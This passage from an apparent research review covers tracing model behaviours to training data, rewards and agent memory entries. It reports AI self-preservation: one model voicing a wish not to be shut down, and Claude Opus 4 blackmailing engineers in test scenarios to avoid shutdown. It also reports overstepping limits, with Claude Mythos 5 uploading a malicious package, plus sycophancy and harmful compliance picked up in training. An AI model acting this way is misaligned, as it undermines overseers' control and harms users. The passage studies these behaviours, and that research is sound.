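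One of the responses expressed a desire not to be shut down. For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring sequences shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the highest-scoring sequences were about survival instinct and AIs with humanlike emotions. Anthropic then translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish and rescored the ten most influential English sequences. Their influence on the translations was much stronger in the larger models.

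Most of the influence on a typical response came from a small fraction of the training data, but no single sequence contributed much. Anthropic concluded that the models were not reproducing individual training examples word for word.

Anthropic ruled out repeated retraining as too expensive, so all of these results are estimates. The shift from shared words to shared themes is unlikely to be noise, but it may only reflect how larger models represent text. It also doesn't show that removing the sequences about survival instinct would have changed the response. The study left out fine-tuning, which most later work has focused on.

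### Tracing a trait instead of one answer

Influence functions usually estimate how training examples affected a single answer, but an answer contains much besides the trait that worries the developer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon and remarks on identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

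Concept Influence starts from the trait. A trait such as malice often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, a pattern of internal signals that grows stronger as the trait does. The method estimates which training examples would push the activations furthest in that direction. For the revenge answer, it found examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all from the harmful part of the data.

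Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Each dataset was half sound and half flawed. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models and had another model rate how "evil" the answers were, from 0 to 100.

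Removing those examples lowered the rating substantially on every dataset, and Concept Influence chose them better than ordinary influence functions did. In the reverse test, training on all the insecure-code data gave a rating of only about 1, while training on just the examples that the methods ranked highest gave a rating about ten times as high. These results confirm that the selected examples caused the trait as a group, but they don't confirm the score of any one example.

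The paper's headline 20-fold speed-up comes from a simpler method called a vector filter, which took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples. Concept Influence itself took 1,170 seconds, about the same as ordinary influence functions. The filter calculates no gradients and only measures how strongly each training example activates the trait's direction. It did well when the training data resembled the questions used to test for the trait, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, presumably because incorrect sums don't resemble evil behaviour. The filter is therefore least reliable when the training data that causes a trait doesn't resemble it, which is when a developer most needs help.

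The vector filter did best on a more realistic task. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the human-written OpenAssistant conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent of conversations that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. This result is useful, but the evil ratings were low throughout. Training on less data also tends to keep the rating down, so the filter may not be the only cause of the difference.

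### Accidental patterns in the Tülu 3 data

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They argue that such failures occur because developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate datasets. Each dataset teaches one behaviour, but its prompts also share accidental features, and the model learns to treat those features as cues for that behaviour.

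They tested this on Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that AI2 fine-tuned on about 940,000 published examples. Their tool, TURF, first uses a language model to describe each training prompt and each response in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Given a faulty response, TURF picks out the phrases that describe the fault and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses. It then counts which features appear most often in the corresponding prompts, which identifies a pattern in the data rather than individual documents that caused the fault.

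Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when nobody had asked for any. TURF linked this to formal and elaborate wording, which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. For instance, 85 percent of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the data are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3's answers also named AI2 as the maker of other companies' models. TURF traced that to just 220 prompts that teach Tülu 3 who made it.

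A third pattern involved mathematics questions containing LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. In one dataset, 23 percent of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07 percent in the other mathematics datasets. In the same dataset, 65 percent of the responses use a Python algebra package that Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the package 50 percent more often and got fewer answers right, because it made up the package's output. This experiment confirms that LaTeX triggers the behaviour, but it altered the prompts and not the training data, so the link to that one dataset is still an inference, though a very plausible one.

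For another fault, the researchers did change the training data. The coconot dataset has about 11,000 prompts that teach Tülu 3 to push back on users. Roughly 250 ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. After training on these, the model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples, and it denied fewer true inventions when there were fewer examples. Adding correctly answered questions about real inventions also reduced these denials, as did leaving out the rest of coconot. Every version still rejected more than 90 percent of the false inventions. The experiment confirms that about 0.03 percent of the data contributed to the fault, and that the rest of coconot made it worse. The retraining covered only supervised fine-tuning, so the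 size of the effect after reinforcement learning is uncertain.

### A preference habit that filtering reduced

A careful reader might have suspected some of the examples in both Kowal's flawed datasets and the coconot questions. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* began with a side effect that nobody had introduced on purpose. OLMo 2 7B was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The model refused certain harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

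Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected 150 prompts on which the model had switched from refusing to complying. For each prompt, it subtracted the activations for the old response from those for the new one, then averaged the differences into a single direction, called a probe. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, it likewise subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused.

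Goodfire then repeated the DPO stage with altered data and tested the results on 120 held-out prompts:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all data from 4 of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not hurt the model's performance in mathematics or instruction following, but swapping them slightly lowered its mathematics score. Ranking the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using another language model to judge each pair. The probe also gave the largest reduction, although both alternatives did better when Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs it tried.

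This is one of the clearest successes so far, because Goodfire studied a habit that arose naturally and retrained the model to test the attribution. But it didn't test the 30,000 pairs, which make up 8 percent of the dataset, one at a time, so some of them may have had no effect. Some of the data also favoured the opposite behaviour, with a preferred response that refused and a rejected one that complied, so the habit was the net effect of conflicting examples.

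Goodfire found similar side effects in newer preference data. It examined Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3, and the preference data of Tülu 3, using models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Training on these datasets improved general performance but made the models worse at resisting certain harmful requests.

### A preference habit with no removable cause

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the same kind of filtering on a different behaviour, and it failed. They studied the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B and measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, averaged over 11 objections such as "Are you sure?" The rate rose from 12 percent before DPO to 32 percent after.

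No part of the data looked like the cause of the sycophancy. Only 4 percent of the pairs involve more than one exchange with the user. Only 11 pairs contain a factual correction, and the model doesn't give in to a mistaken user in any of them. The preferred responses also agreed with users no more than the rejected ones did. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with Goodfire's method and removed up to 60,000 of them, but the model remained as sycophantic as before.

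That could have been a failure of the probe. Training on random subsets gives stronger evidence. The model needed about 75,000 random pairs to become as sycophantic as the released version, so a developer could discard more than 70 percent of the data at random without making the model less sycophantic. This is the duplicate problem with hundreds of thousands of partial substitutes instead of two.

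Blank and colleagues traced the cause to how AI2 had produced the data. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in to a user's objection. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35 percent of the time. With the labels reversed, so that the tiny model's responses were preferred, the rate was 0.6 percent. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from which model's responses the training favoured.

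They then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the model mostly learned from the contrast between the two teachers.

The attempt to trace sycophancy to individual pairs failed, but tracing it to the choice of teachers succeeded and passed a decisive test. The result covers one kind of sycophancy, on multiple-choice questions, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Still, it shows that failing to find individual examples that caused a behaviour is no evidence that the dataset as a whole didn't cause it.

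### From harmful personas to web pages

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked further back, to pretraining. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model learns about villains and manipulators from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those personas. They tested the two parts of this explanation separately. Their evidence linking the behaviour to the personas is much better than their evidence linking the personas to pretraining documents.

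Researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features that people can often interpret. For each of four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, they compared a version fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects. Fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaking, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and safety.

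They then changed the features while the models were running. About a fifth of the 126 features they had selected could make a well-behaved model misbehave. The strongest, which responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time in Gemma 3 27B, whereas harmful fine-tuning had reached at most 35 percent. Random features almost never had this effect. Weakening one feature in a misaligned version of Gemma 2 brought its rate of misaligned answers close to 1 percent. These interventions confirm that the features can control the behaviour, but they don't show where the features came from.

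Vetter and colleagues looked for the features' origin by searching a million web documents for the text that activated them most strongly. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of mocking political commentary. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the documents came from Olmo 3's corpus instead, and nobody knows whether the models trained on them.

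Fine-tuning the models on the documents did not reliably make them misaligned. Even after a language model had cleaned up the documents and matched each with a suitable prompt, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, and a third of that fine-tuned model's answers were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new prompts and responses inspired by the documents, the misalignment rate for Gemma 3 reached 10.4 percent, with few incoherent answers. New examples inspired by random documents gave a rate of 4.0 percent, so the subject matter contributed to the misalignment.

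None of this tests what the documents did during pretraining. A page about a villain might help a new model form the idea of a villain but do little for a model that already has it. A direct test would leave such pages out of pretraining, but Vetter and colleagues did not have the resources to do that. They identified a kind of text that may have shaped the personas, but their causal claim covers only the features.

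### Tracing behaviour to rollouts

Reinforcement learning is harder to trace, because the training data changes along with the model. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a test with a known answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples planted the association. Reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving extra reward to some of the rollouts that contained QZXBT, but only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. A good attribution method should give its highest ranks to the rollouts that received the extra reward.

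Nautiyal had checked by retraining that boosted rollouts strengthen the habit, using an earlier, closely matched setup in which the extra reward continued throughout training. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points with three different seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change the share. However, with only 20 test prompts, the test could not detect a change smaller than 5 points, so the random rollouts may have had a smaller effect.

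The attribution methods seemed to work at first. The table shows the share of top-ranked rollouts that had received the extra reward. It compares the best method for each seed with a control that ranked rollouts only by gradient size and used no information about frobnitz or QZXBT.

| Seed | Best attribution method | Gradient size alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.404 | 0.422 | 0.094 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.396 | 0.094 |
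| 2 | 0.421 | 0.385 | 0.086 |

The control did slightly better than every attribution method with two of the three seeds. This happened because the training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and learns only if their rewards differ. The extra reward created such differences, so the steps with boosted rollouts tended to have larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, not the rollouts that taught it to say QZXBT. They also used a single gradient for each step, so they could not tell apart the rollouts within it.

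Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout, using new responses because the training logs did not include the original text. Each method's score was how often it ranked a response with QZXBT above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Nautiyal had to correct the scores for fluency, because a model that has learned the habit well assigns a higher probability to responses with QZXBT anyway. After that correction, the attribution method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 with the three seeds, while gradient size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74.

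Only gradient size was useful with seed 0, and only the attribution method was useful with seed 1. But when Nautiyal generated new responses from the same seed 1 model, the attribution score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. A researcher who ran the experiment once could therefore have reported either a success or a failure.

Individual tokens gave a more consistent signal. The gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from real responses, with a similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 across the three seeds. Some agreement is expected, because the target also consists of gradients for QZXBT. But the context matters too, because there was no such agreement with a target built by putting QZXBT at the start of a reply. In a whole response, the gradients for all the other tokens obscure the signal from these few.

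These results come from one planted word in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a simple text search would have found the responsible rollouts. Larger models may behave differently. But if attribution is this unstable when the cause is known and easy to spot, a single run is not enough to explain a subtle habit in a large model.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case in a widely used product is a harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1 and users complained that the model was too familiar. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release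 and "gremlin" by 52 percent, though nobody was very worried.

The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and for the "Nerdy" one OpenAI instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

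The prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the rollouts with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

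The model received this reward only when it had the Nerdy prompt, yet it also mentioned goblins without the prompt. OpenAI tracked both cases during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to responses without the prompt.

OpenAI also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. Playful responses receive higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins, so goblins become more common in later rollouts. Developers then reuse some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

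OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention them.

There is strong evidence that the reward caused the habit. It favoured the words in question, it applied where the habit was most concentrated, and the habit could plausibly have spread from there. However, OpenAI reports comparisons and tracking, but no training run without the reward. The drop in March shows what happened when users could no longer select the Nerdy prompt, which is different from removing the reward.

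The missing run matters most for judging the other possible causes. If mentions with and without the prompt rise together, the habit may be spreading from one setting to the other, or something else may be raising both, such as another reward that slightly favours whimsical language or fine-tuning data that already contained goblins. A slight preference that applied to all conversations could matter as much as a strong one that applied to a few. OpenAI's audit found one reward that clearly favoured creatures, but it didn't show that the other rewards had no effect.

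OpenAI could have separated these causes by training four models from the same checkpoint: one with both the reward and the creature examples, one with neither, and one with each alone. Instead, it removed both from later training. That is a sensible way to get rid of the goblins, but if they disappear, nobody will know which change was responsible.

### Other searches by developers

Anthropic has published several investigations of its Claude models, with mixed results. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into readable text, and the explanations suggested that the model was treating some users as native speakers of another language. Researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. This fault matches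 the symptom so closely that it is very likely the cause, though the direct test would be to train the model without that data.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* deals with a more serious behaviour. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96 percent of the time to avoid being shut down. Anthropic considered whether rewards during later training had accidentally encouraged this, or whether it came from the pretrained model and later training did too little to discourage it. The company now thinks the second explanation largely accounts for the behaviour.

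Part of the evidence is a smaller training run that concentrated on alignment data. It reduced the behaviour only slightly and then stopped helping, which supports the view that the alignment data was too weak. It is less informative about the first explanation, because the run left out many of the rewards that might have done the harm. These explanations concern a whole stage of training, and nobody has traced the blackmail to particular documents.

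During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while insisting in its written reasoning that the internet it could reach was simulated. In a third search, Anthropic looked through its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of this biased reasoning, but could not identify a single root cause. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic took this to suggest that its training tasks do not directly encourage such reasoning.

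That inference is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduces biased reasoning. A steady rate could therefore mean that the other tasks have no effect, or that they encourage biased reasoning just enough to cancel the reduction. Only training without the suspected tasks would show which is true. Adding alignment tasks is a confirmed way to reduce the behaviour, but it may work without acting on the original cause.

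### What is achievable at each unit

The size of the unit makes a large difference to what researchers can establish at present.

| Unit | What attribution can deliver | Strongest check so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining document | Themes that may have shaped a behaviour | Fine-tuning on the documents, which did not reproduce it (Vetter and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning example | Groups of hundreds to tens of thousands that contribute to a behaviour | Removing the group and retraining (Murray and colleagues, Goodfire) |
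| Data source or teacher model | The source of a behaviour, even if no example looks suspicious | Leaving out sources or reversing labels (Goodfire, Blank and colleagues) |
| Reward | A well-supported suspect | Comparing the scores of matched rollouts (OpenAI) |
| Rollout | No reliable ranking yet | A planted habit in a small model (Nautiyal) |

Attribution works better for larger units partly because there are fewer of them to test. Testing each of the 20 models that wrote OLMo 2's preference data would take 20 repeats of the DPO stage, while testing each preference pair would take 378,000. The effect of a whole source is also more likely to be distinguishable from the variation between runs. A developer with access to the data can therefore start by leaving out whole sources, then search for individual examples only within the sources that affect the behaviour. If that search finds nothing,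 as with sycophancy, the developer can still replace the source.

However, leaving out four of the 20 models also removed their useful responses, so Goodfire had to check that the trained model's mathematics had not suffered. Sixteen percent of the harmful behaviour remained. It may come from the other 16 models or from training before DPO, so even this successful search does not show that the other sources had no effect.

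## Tracing an output to a memory update

A memory entry is easier to trace than a training example, because the model's parameters are the same with and without it. To find out what an entry did, one can delete it, run the system again and compare the outputs. Sometimes a log of what the system read is enough to prove that an entry had no effect on a past output.

### How an external memory works

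Most systems with an external memory are agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools and receiving the results. The agent writes an entry, such as a fact about the user or a lesson from a finished task. Later it retrieves the entries that best match the current situation and adds their text to the prompt. It also occasionally updates, merges or deletes entries. In the simplest design that Jiang and colleagues describe, each entry is a separate piece of text, and the system retrieves the few whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Other designs organise entries around people and topics, or periodically condense them into summaries.

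In the formula for the output, $y \sim f_\theta(x, R(M, q))$, the parameters $\theta$ stay fixed at every step. Memory can therefore affect a step's output only through the retrieved text, $R(M, q)$, which a researcher can save, read and edit.

### Deleting an entry and rerunning

The basic test is to copy the agent's state just before a decision, delete the memory entry from one copy, and compare the two copies' probabilities for the next action. In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) run each version from its own copy because a test question can cause the system to write to memory. If the model's probabilities are available, the comparison takes a few model calls and needs no repeated sampling.

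The deletion has to be made directly in the memory store. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that when a user asked an agent to forget something, the request changed nothing in most memory systems. A basic retrieval system stored the request as another entry.

In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used paired comparisons to decide which lessons an agent should keep. The agent did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. After each task, the model picked up to five important decisions and wrote a short lesson about each. For each lesson, Yin and colleagues restored the saved prompt for the corresponding decision and computed the action probabilities with and without the lesson. The table shows three of the lessons.

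| Lesson | Original action | Without the lesson | With the lesson | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the desk leads to the target objects | go to | 83.5% | 99.5% | 0.074 |
| The agent has already reached the desk | go to | 83.5% | 14.8% | 0.375 |
| Heat the apple without opening the microwave | open | 93.5% | 0.5% | 0.806 |

The first two lessons concern the same decision. The task was to look at an alarm clock under a lamp, and the agent was still in the middle of the room. Both lessons describe the same successful move, but the second describes it as finished, so the agent tended to look around instead of going to the desk. The third lesson came from a failure in which the agent put an apple in the microwave but never used the heat command. With this lesson in the prompt, the probability of that command rose from 6 percent to almost 99 percent.

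The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities without the lesson, $P$, and with it, $P'$:

$$D = H\!\left(\frac{P + P'}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(P')}{2}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It gives the average amount that an observer learns from one action about whether the lesson was in the prompt.

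$D$ was close to zero for most of the 2,785 lessons tested, but this does not show that those lessons had no effect. Yin and colleagues reject a lesson from a successful decision if $D$ is below 0.05. A lesson that raised an action's probability from 50 to 75 percent would have a $D$ of 0.049 and be rejected. In ALFWorld, they scored only the first token of each action, usually the verb, so a lesson that changed which object the agent picked up could score zero. They tested each lesson only at the decision it came from, although it might matter more in an unfamiliar room.

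The first lesson also shows why the output has to be specified. If the agent always takes its most probable action, it goes to the desk with or without the lesson, so the lesson has no effect on that choice. If the agent samples its actions, the lesson reduces the probability of doing something else from 16.5 to 0.5 percent.

Testers can't see the probabilities of some commercial models, so they have to estimate them by sampling. Yin and colleagues give an error bound for these estimates. With two possible actions, a tester needs about 4,060 samples with the entry and as many without it to measure the change in a probability to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. That is a lot of sampling for one decision, but it takes far less computation than retraining a large model.

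A tester can also let the agent carry on and compare what it achieves. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) did this with agents that had spent 30 hours keeping notes in a world of blocks. The world started with enough blocks for two towers, but an agent could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory files, its average fell from six towers to two. Its scores on three other goals did not change. This is convincing evidence that the notes supported the skill, because the agent fell back to what the original blocks allowed. The evidence that the notes did not affect the other scores is weaker, because each comparison used only five runs per version.

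### Retrieved or used

An agent may retrieve a memory entry and ignore it. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, studied this in 8,000 recorded attempts at software tasks, using three memory systems. Success rates with memory were within 0.4 percentage points of the agent's 73 percent without it. The entries may have had no effect, or their effects may have cancelled out or been too small to detect.

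Xu and colleagues had a language model judge each retrieved entry by comparing it with all the information the agent already had, then following the agent's later actions. Most entries were irrelevant, and in each system the agent left between 51 and 80 percent of the relevant ones unused. It acted on 714 entries, of which 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference and 213 had an unclear effect. About half the time, the agent first acted on an entry at a later step than the one where it first received it, so a test of only the next action would have missed the use.

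The judge decides whether an agent used a memory entry by checking what the agent had planned before reading it. Suppose an entry recommends adding a delay between a program's attempts to fetch data, and the agent adds one immediately after reading it. If the agent had only looked at the code before then, the judge credits the entry. If the agent had already decided to add a delay, the judge does not. If the agent had only wondered whether a delay was needed, the judge leaves the question open.

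This is a sensible way to read a record, but it cannot show that an entry had no effect. An agent that already had a plan might have abandoned it without the entry's support, just as the first lesson in the table made an already likely action almost certain. Xu and colleagues describe their label "none" as "unestablished attribution, not a demonstrated zero effect". They also did not measure how often the judge agrees with people. The judge is useful for choosing which entries to test, but measuring their effect requires a rerun.

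### Attributing an action to parts of the history

If nobody knows which entry to suspect, a researcher can search the whole history of the task. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the history to the model one part at a time and record how probable the agent's eventual action $a$ becomes. The score of part $C_i$ is

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

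They then examine the highest-scoring parts sentence by sentence, measuring how far the probability falls when they remove a sentence and how well that sentence alone supports the action.

In one case, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In another case, a customer asked about a late delivery and the agent issued a refund, apparently because its memory contained high ratings for past refunds. Neither task produced an error message, so an ordinary search for failures would have missed both.

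In 94 percent of cases, the method's top-ranked sentence was one that human annotators had also picked, compared with 81 percent for removing sentences alone. But the test covered only eight histories and one model. The annotators also judged what seemed important, so their choices are not experimental evidence of a cause.

The score for a whole part also differs from the effect of deleting it. Suppose two entries both recommend a refund, and the first raises the probability of a refund from 10 to 90 percent. If the second adds nothing further, it scores zero and the first gets all the credit. Yet deleting either one might change nothing, because the other is still there. Deleting an entry will also understate its effect if the agent has repeated it in its written reasoning and that reasoning is kept.

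### When a log proves that an entry had no effect

Zero effect can be proved for a past run if four conditions hold:

- The parameters stayed fixed.
- The decoding settings and all random choices, including those of the agent's tools, are the same in the comparison.
- The log records everything the system read and wrote.
- The system never read the entry, and the entry did not affect anything that the system did read.

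The proof compares the run, step by step, with the same run without the entry. At the first step, the agent retrieves the same text, so its prompt is the same. With the same parameters and random choices, it produces the same output. Its tools return the same results, and it makes the same changes to the rest of the store. The second step then starts from the same situation, and so on to the end. Every output is identical, so the effect is exactly zero and the proof needs no tolerance $\varepsilon$ or statistical test.

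This is stronger than any result from sampling prompts, but it covers only outputs in the log. It could show that a note about someone's health did not affect last month's loan decision, but not that the note won't affect a decision next month. If the agent samples its actions, it might have asked a different question in another run and retrieved the note. A claim about every possible run would need a proof that no run reads the note.

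If the whole run is repeatable, deleting the entry and getting identical outputs also proves that the entry had no effect. The argument from the log is most useful when a rerun is impossible, for example because the agent has already sent an email or issued a refund.

### Entries merged into summaries

The condition that the system never read the entry is the most likely to fail. Even if an agent never retrieved the entry when answering a question, the process that maintains its memory may have merged the entry into a summary that the agent did retrieve. This merging, called consolidation, can change behaviour a great deal.

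In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it turn them into general lessons, which it rewrote after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53 percent of the puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of revision. The solutions were the same, so the damage came from how the model rewrote its memory. Newer models also became less accurate when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 percent with it and fell to 68 percent after 400 steps.

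The effect of one experience therefore depends on when it arrived and what the model merged it with. To recreate the memory that would exist if the experience had never happened, one would have to restore the store as it was before the experience and repeat every later revision without it. Deleting the original record, or even a sentence in the latest summary, does not achieve this.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured what remains after an ordinary deletion. They gave an agent a secret code, let the system build a summary of its records and then deleted the record containing the code. One direct question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases. A matched agent that had never received the code never produced it, so the recovery was due to the earlier exposure.

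The code survived in this test because the summary was a copy of the records joined together. In the third of cases where models failed to recover the code, the deleted text was still in the prompt, so a failure to recover information does not prove that it is gone. Some models gave the right code in a format that the scoring program rejected. In a separate test, the code survived only as its parts, held in different records. Models that knew the rule for combining them rebuilt the code in 62 to 99 percent of cases.

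Saleh and colleagues removed every summary derived from a deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. In the settings they tested, the deleted record could then no longer be recovered. This method works only if the system keeps a complete list of the records that went into each summary, known as provenance. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls provenance "usually the first casualty of consolidation", because consolidation merges many records with known sources into one summary that doesn't identify them.

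*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployed system that lost source information when it merged entries. The software rebuilt the entries' labels from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any source information not on the list. The developers now check that the total number of supporting records is the same before and after each merge. Another remedy, in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), is for each merged entry to inherit links to all the sources of the entries it replaces. These links may be incomplete from the start because, according to *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), the sources a model cites when it writes an entry may cover only part of the history behind it.

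If a system merges memory entries in pairs and then keeps merging the results in pairs, one summary can descend from 1,024 entries after ten rounds. Some of those entries may have contributed nothing to the final wording, but even complete links cannot show which ones.

Keeping the original records avoids much of this problem and may not reduce performance. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to consolidate, the agents mostly kept raw records and were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate. The drawback is that the store keeps growing.

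### Changed retrieval, changed situations and fine-tuning

An entry can also affect an output by changing which other entries the agent retrieves. Suppose the agent retrieves the two closest matches, and three entries have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Deleting the third changes nothing, but deleting the first brings the third into the prompt. So the first entry may matter because it keeps out a useful one, even if its own text is irrelevant. A judge looking for signs of that text in the agent's actions would call the entry unused, but deleting it could change the answer. Meng and colleagues look for a related fault by changing unrelated information in a store and checking whether the answer to a fixed question changes.

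Even an entry that the agent never retrieves can have this kind of effect. Keyword search often gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole store, so deleting one entry can reorder the others. Yin and colleagues' store holds 2,000 lessons and discards those with low confidence when it is full, so an unread lesson could also push out one that the agent would have used. Proving that an entry had no effect therefore requires a log of how the system ranked and discarded entries, as well as the text it placed in the prompt.

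An entry can also affect later steps through the agent's actions. Suppose an entry leads a coding agent to open a file at step 2, and the agent fixes a bug there at step 9. Deleting the entry from the prompt at step 9 may change nothing, because the file is already open. To measure the full effect, one has to restart at step 2 without the entry and let the agent make its own choices from there. This applies Rege's distinction between replaying later events and letting them change to steps within a single task.

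Such reruns are noisier than a comparison at one saved decision. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, two runs of the same agent without memory differed in outcome on about 36 of the 500 tasks. If a single rerun without an entry fails, the entry may have been necessary, or the failure may have been due to chance.

The proof fails completely once a developer fine-tunes the model on its memories, because the parameters would then be different without the entry. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that removes medical information from both a model's parameters and its memory store, and compares this with removing it from only one of them. So far the method is a prototype tested under controlled conditions. An entry can affect training even if the fine-tuning data never quotes it, because the data may include transcripts of work in which the entry changed what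 the agent did.

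## Training data that looks inert and is not

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, including transcripts from earlier versions of the same system. An auditor who wants to show that such a dataset had no effect on some behaviour may be tempted to read it and argue as follows:

1. The data contains nothing related to the behaviour.
2. Data that contains nothing related to a behaviour cannot affect it.
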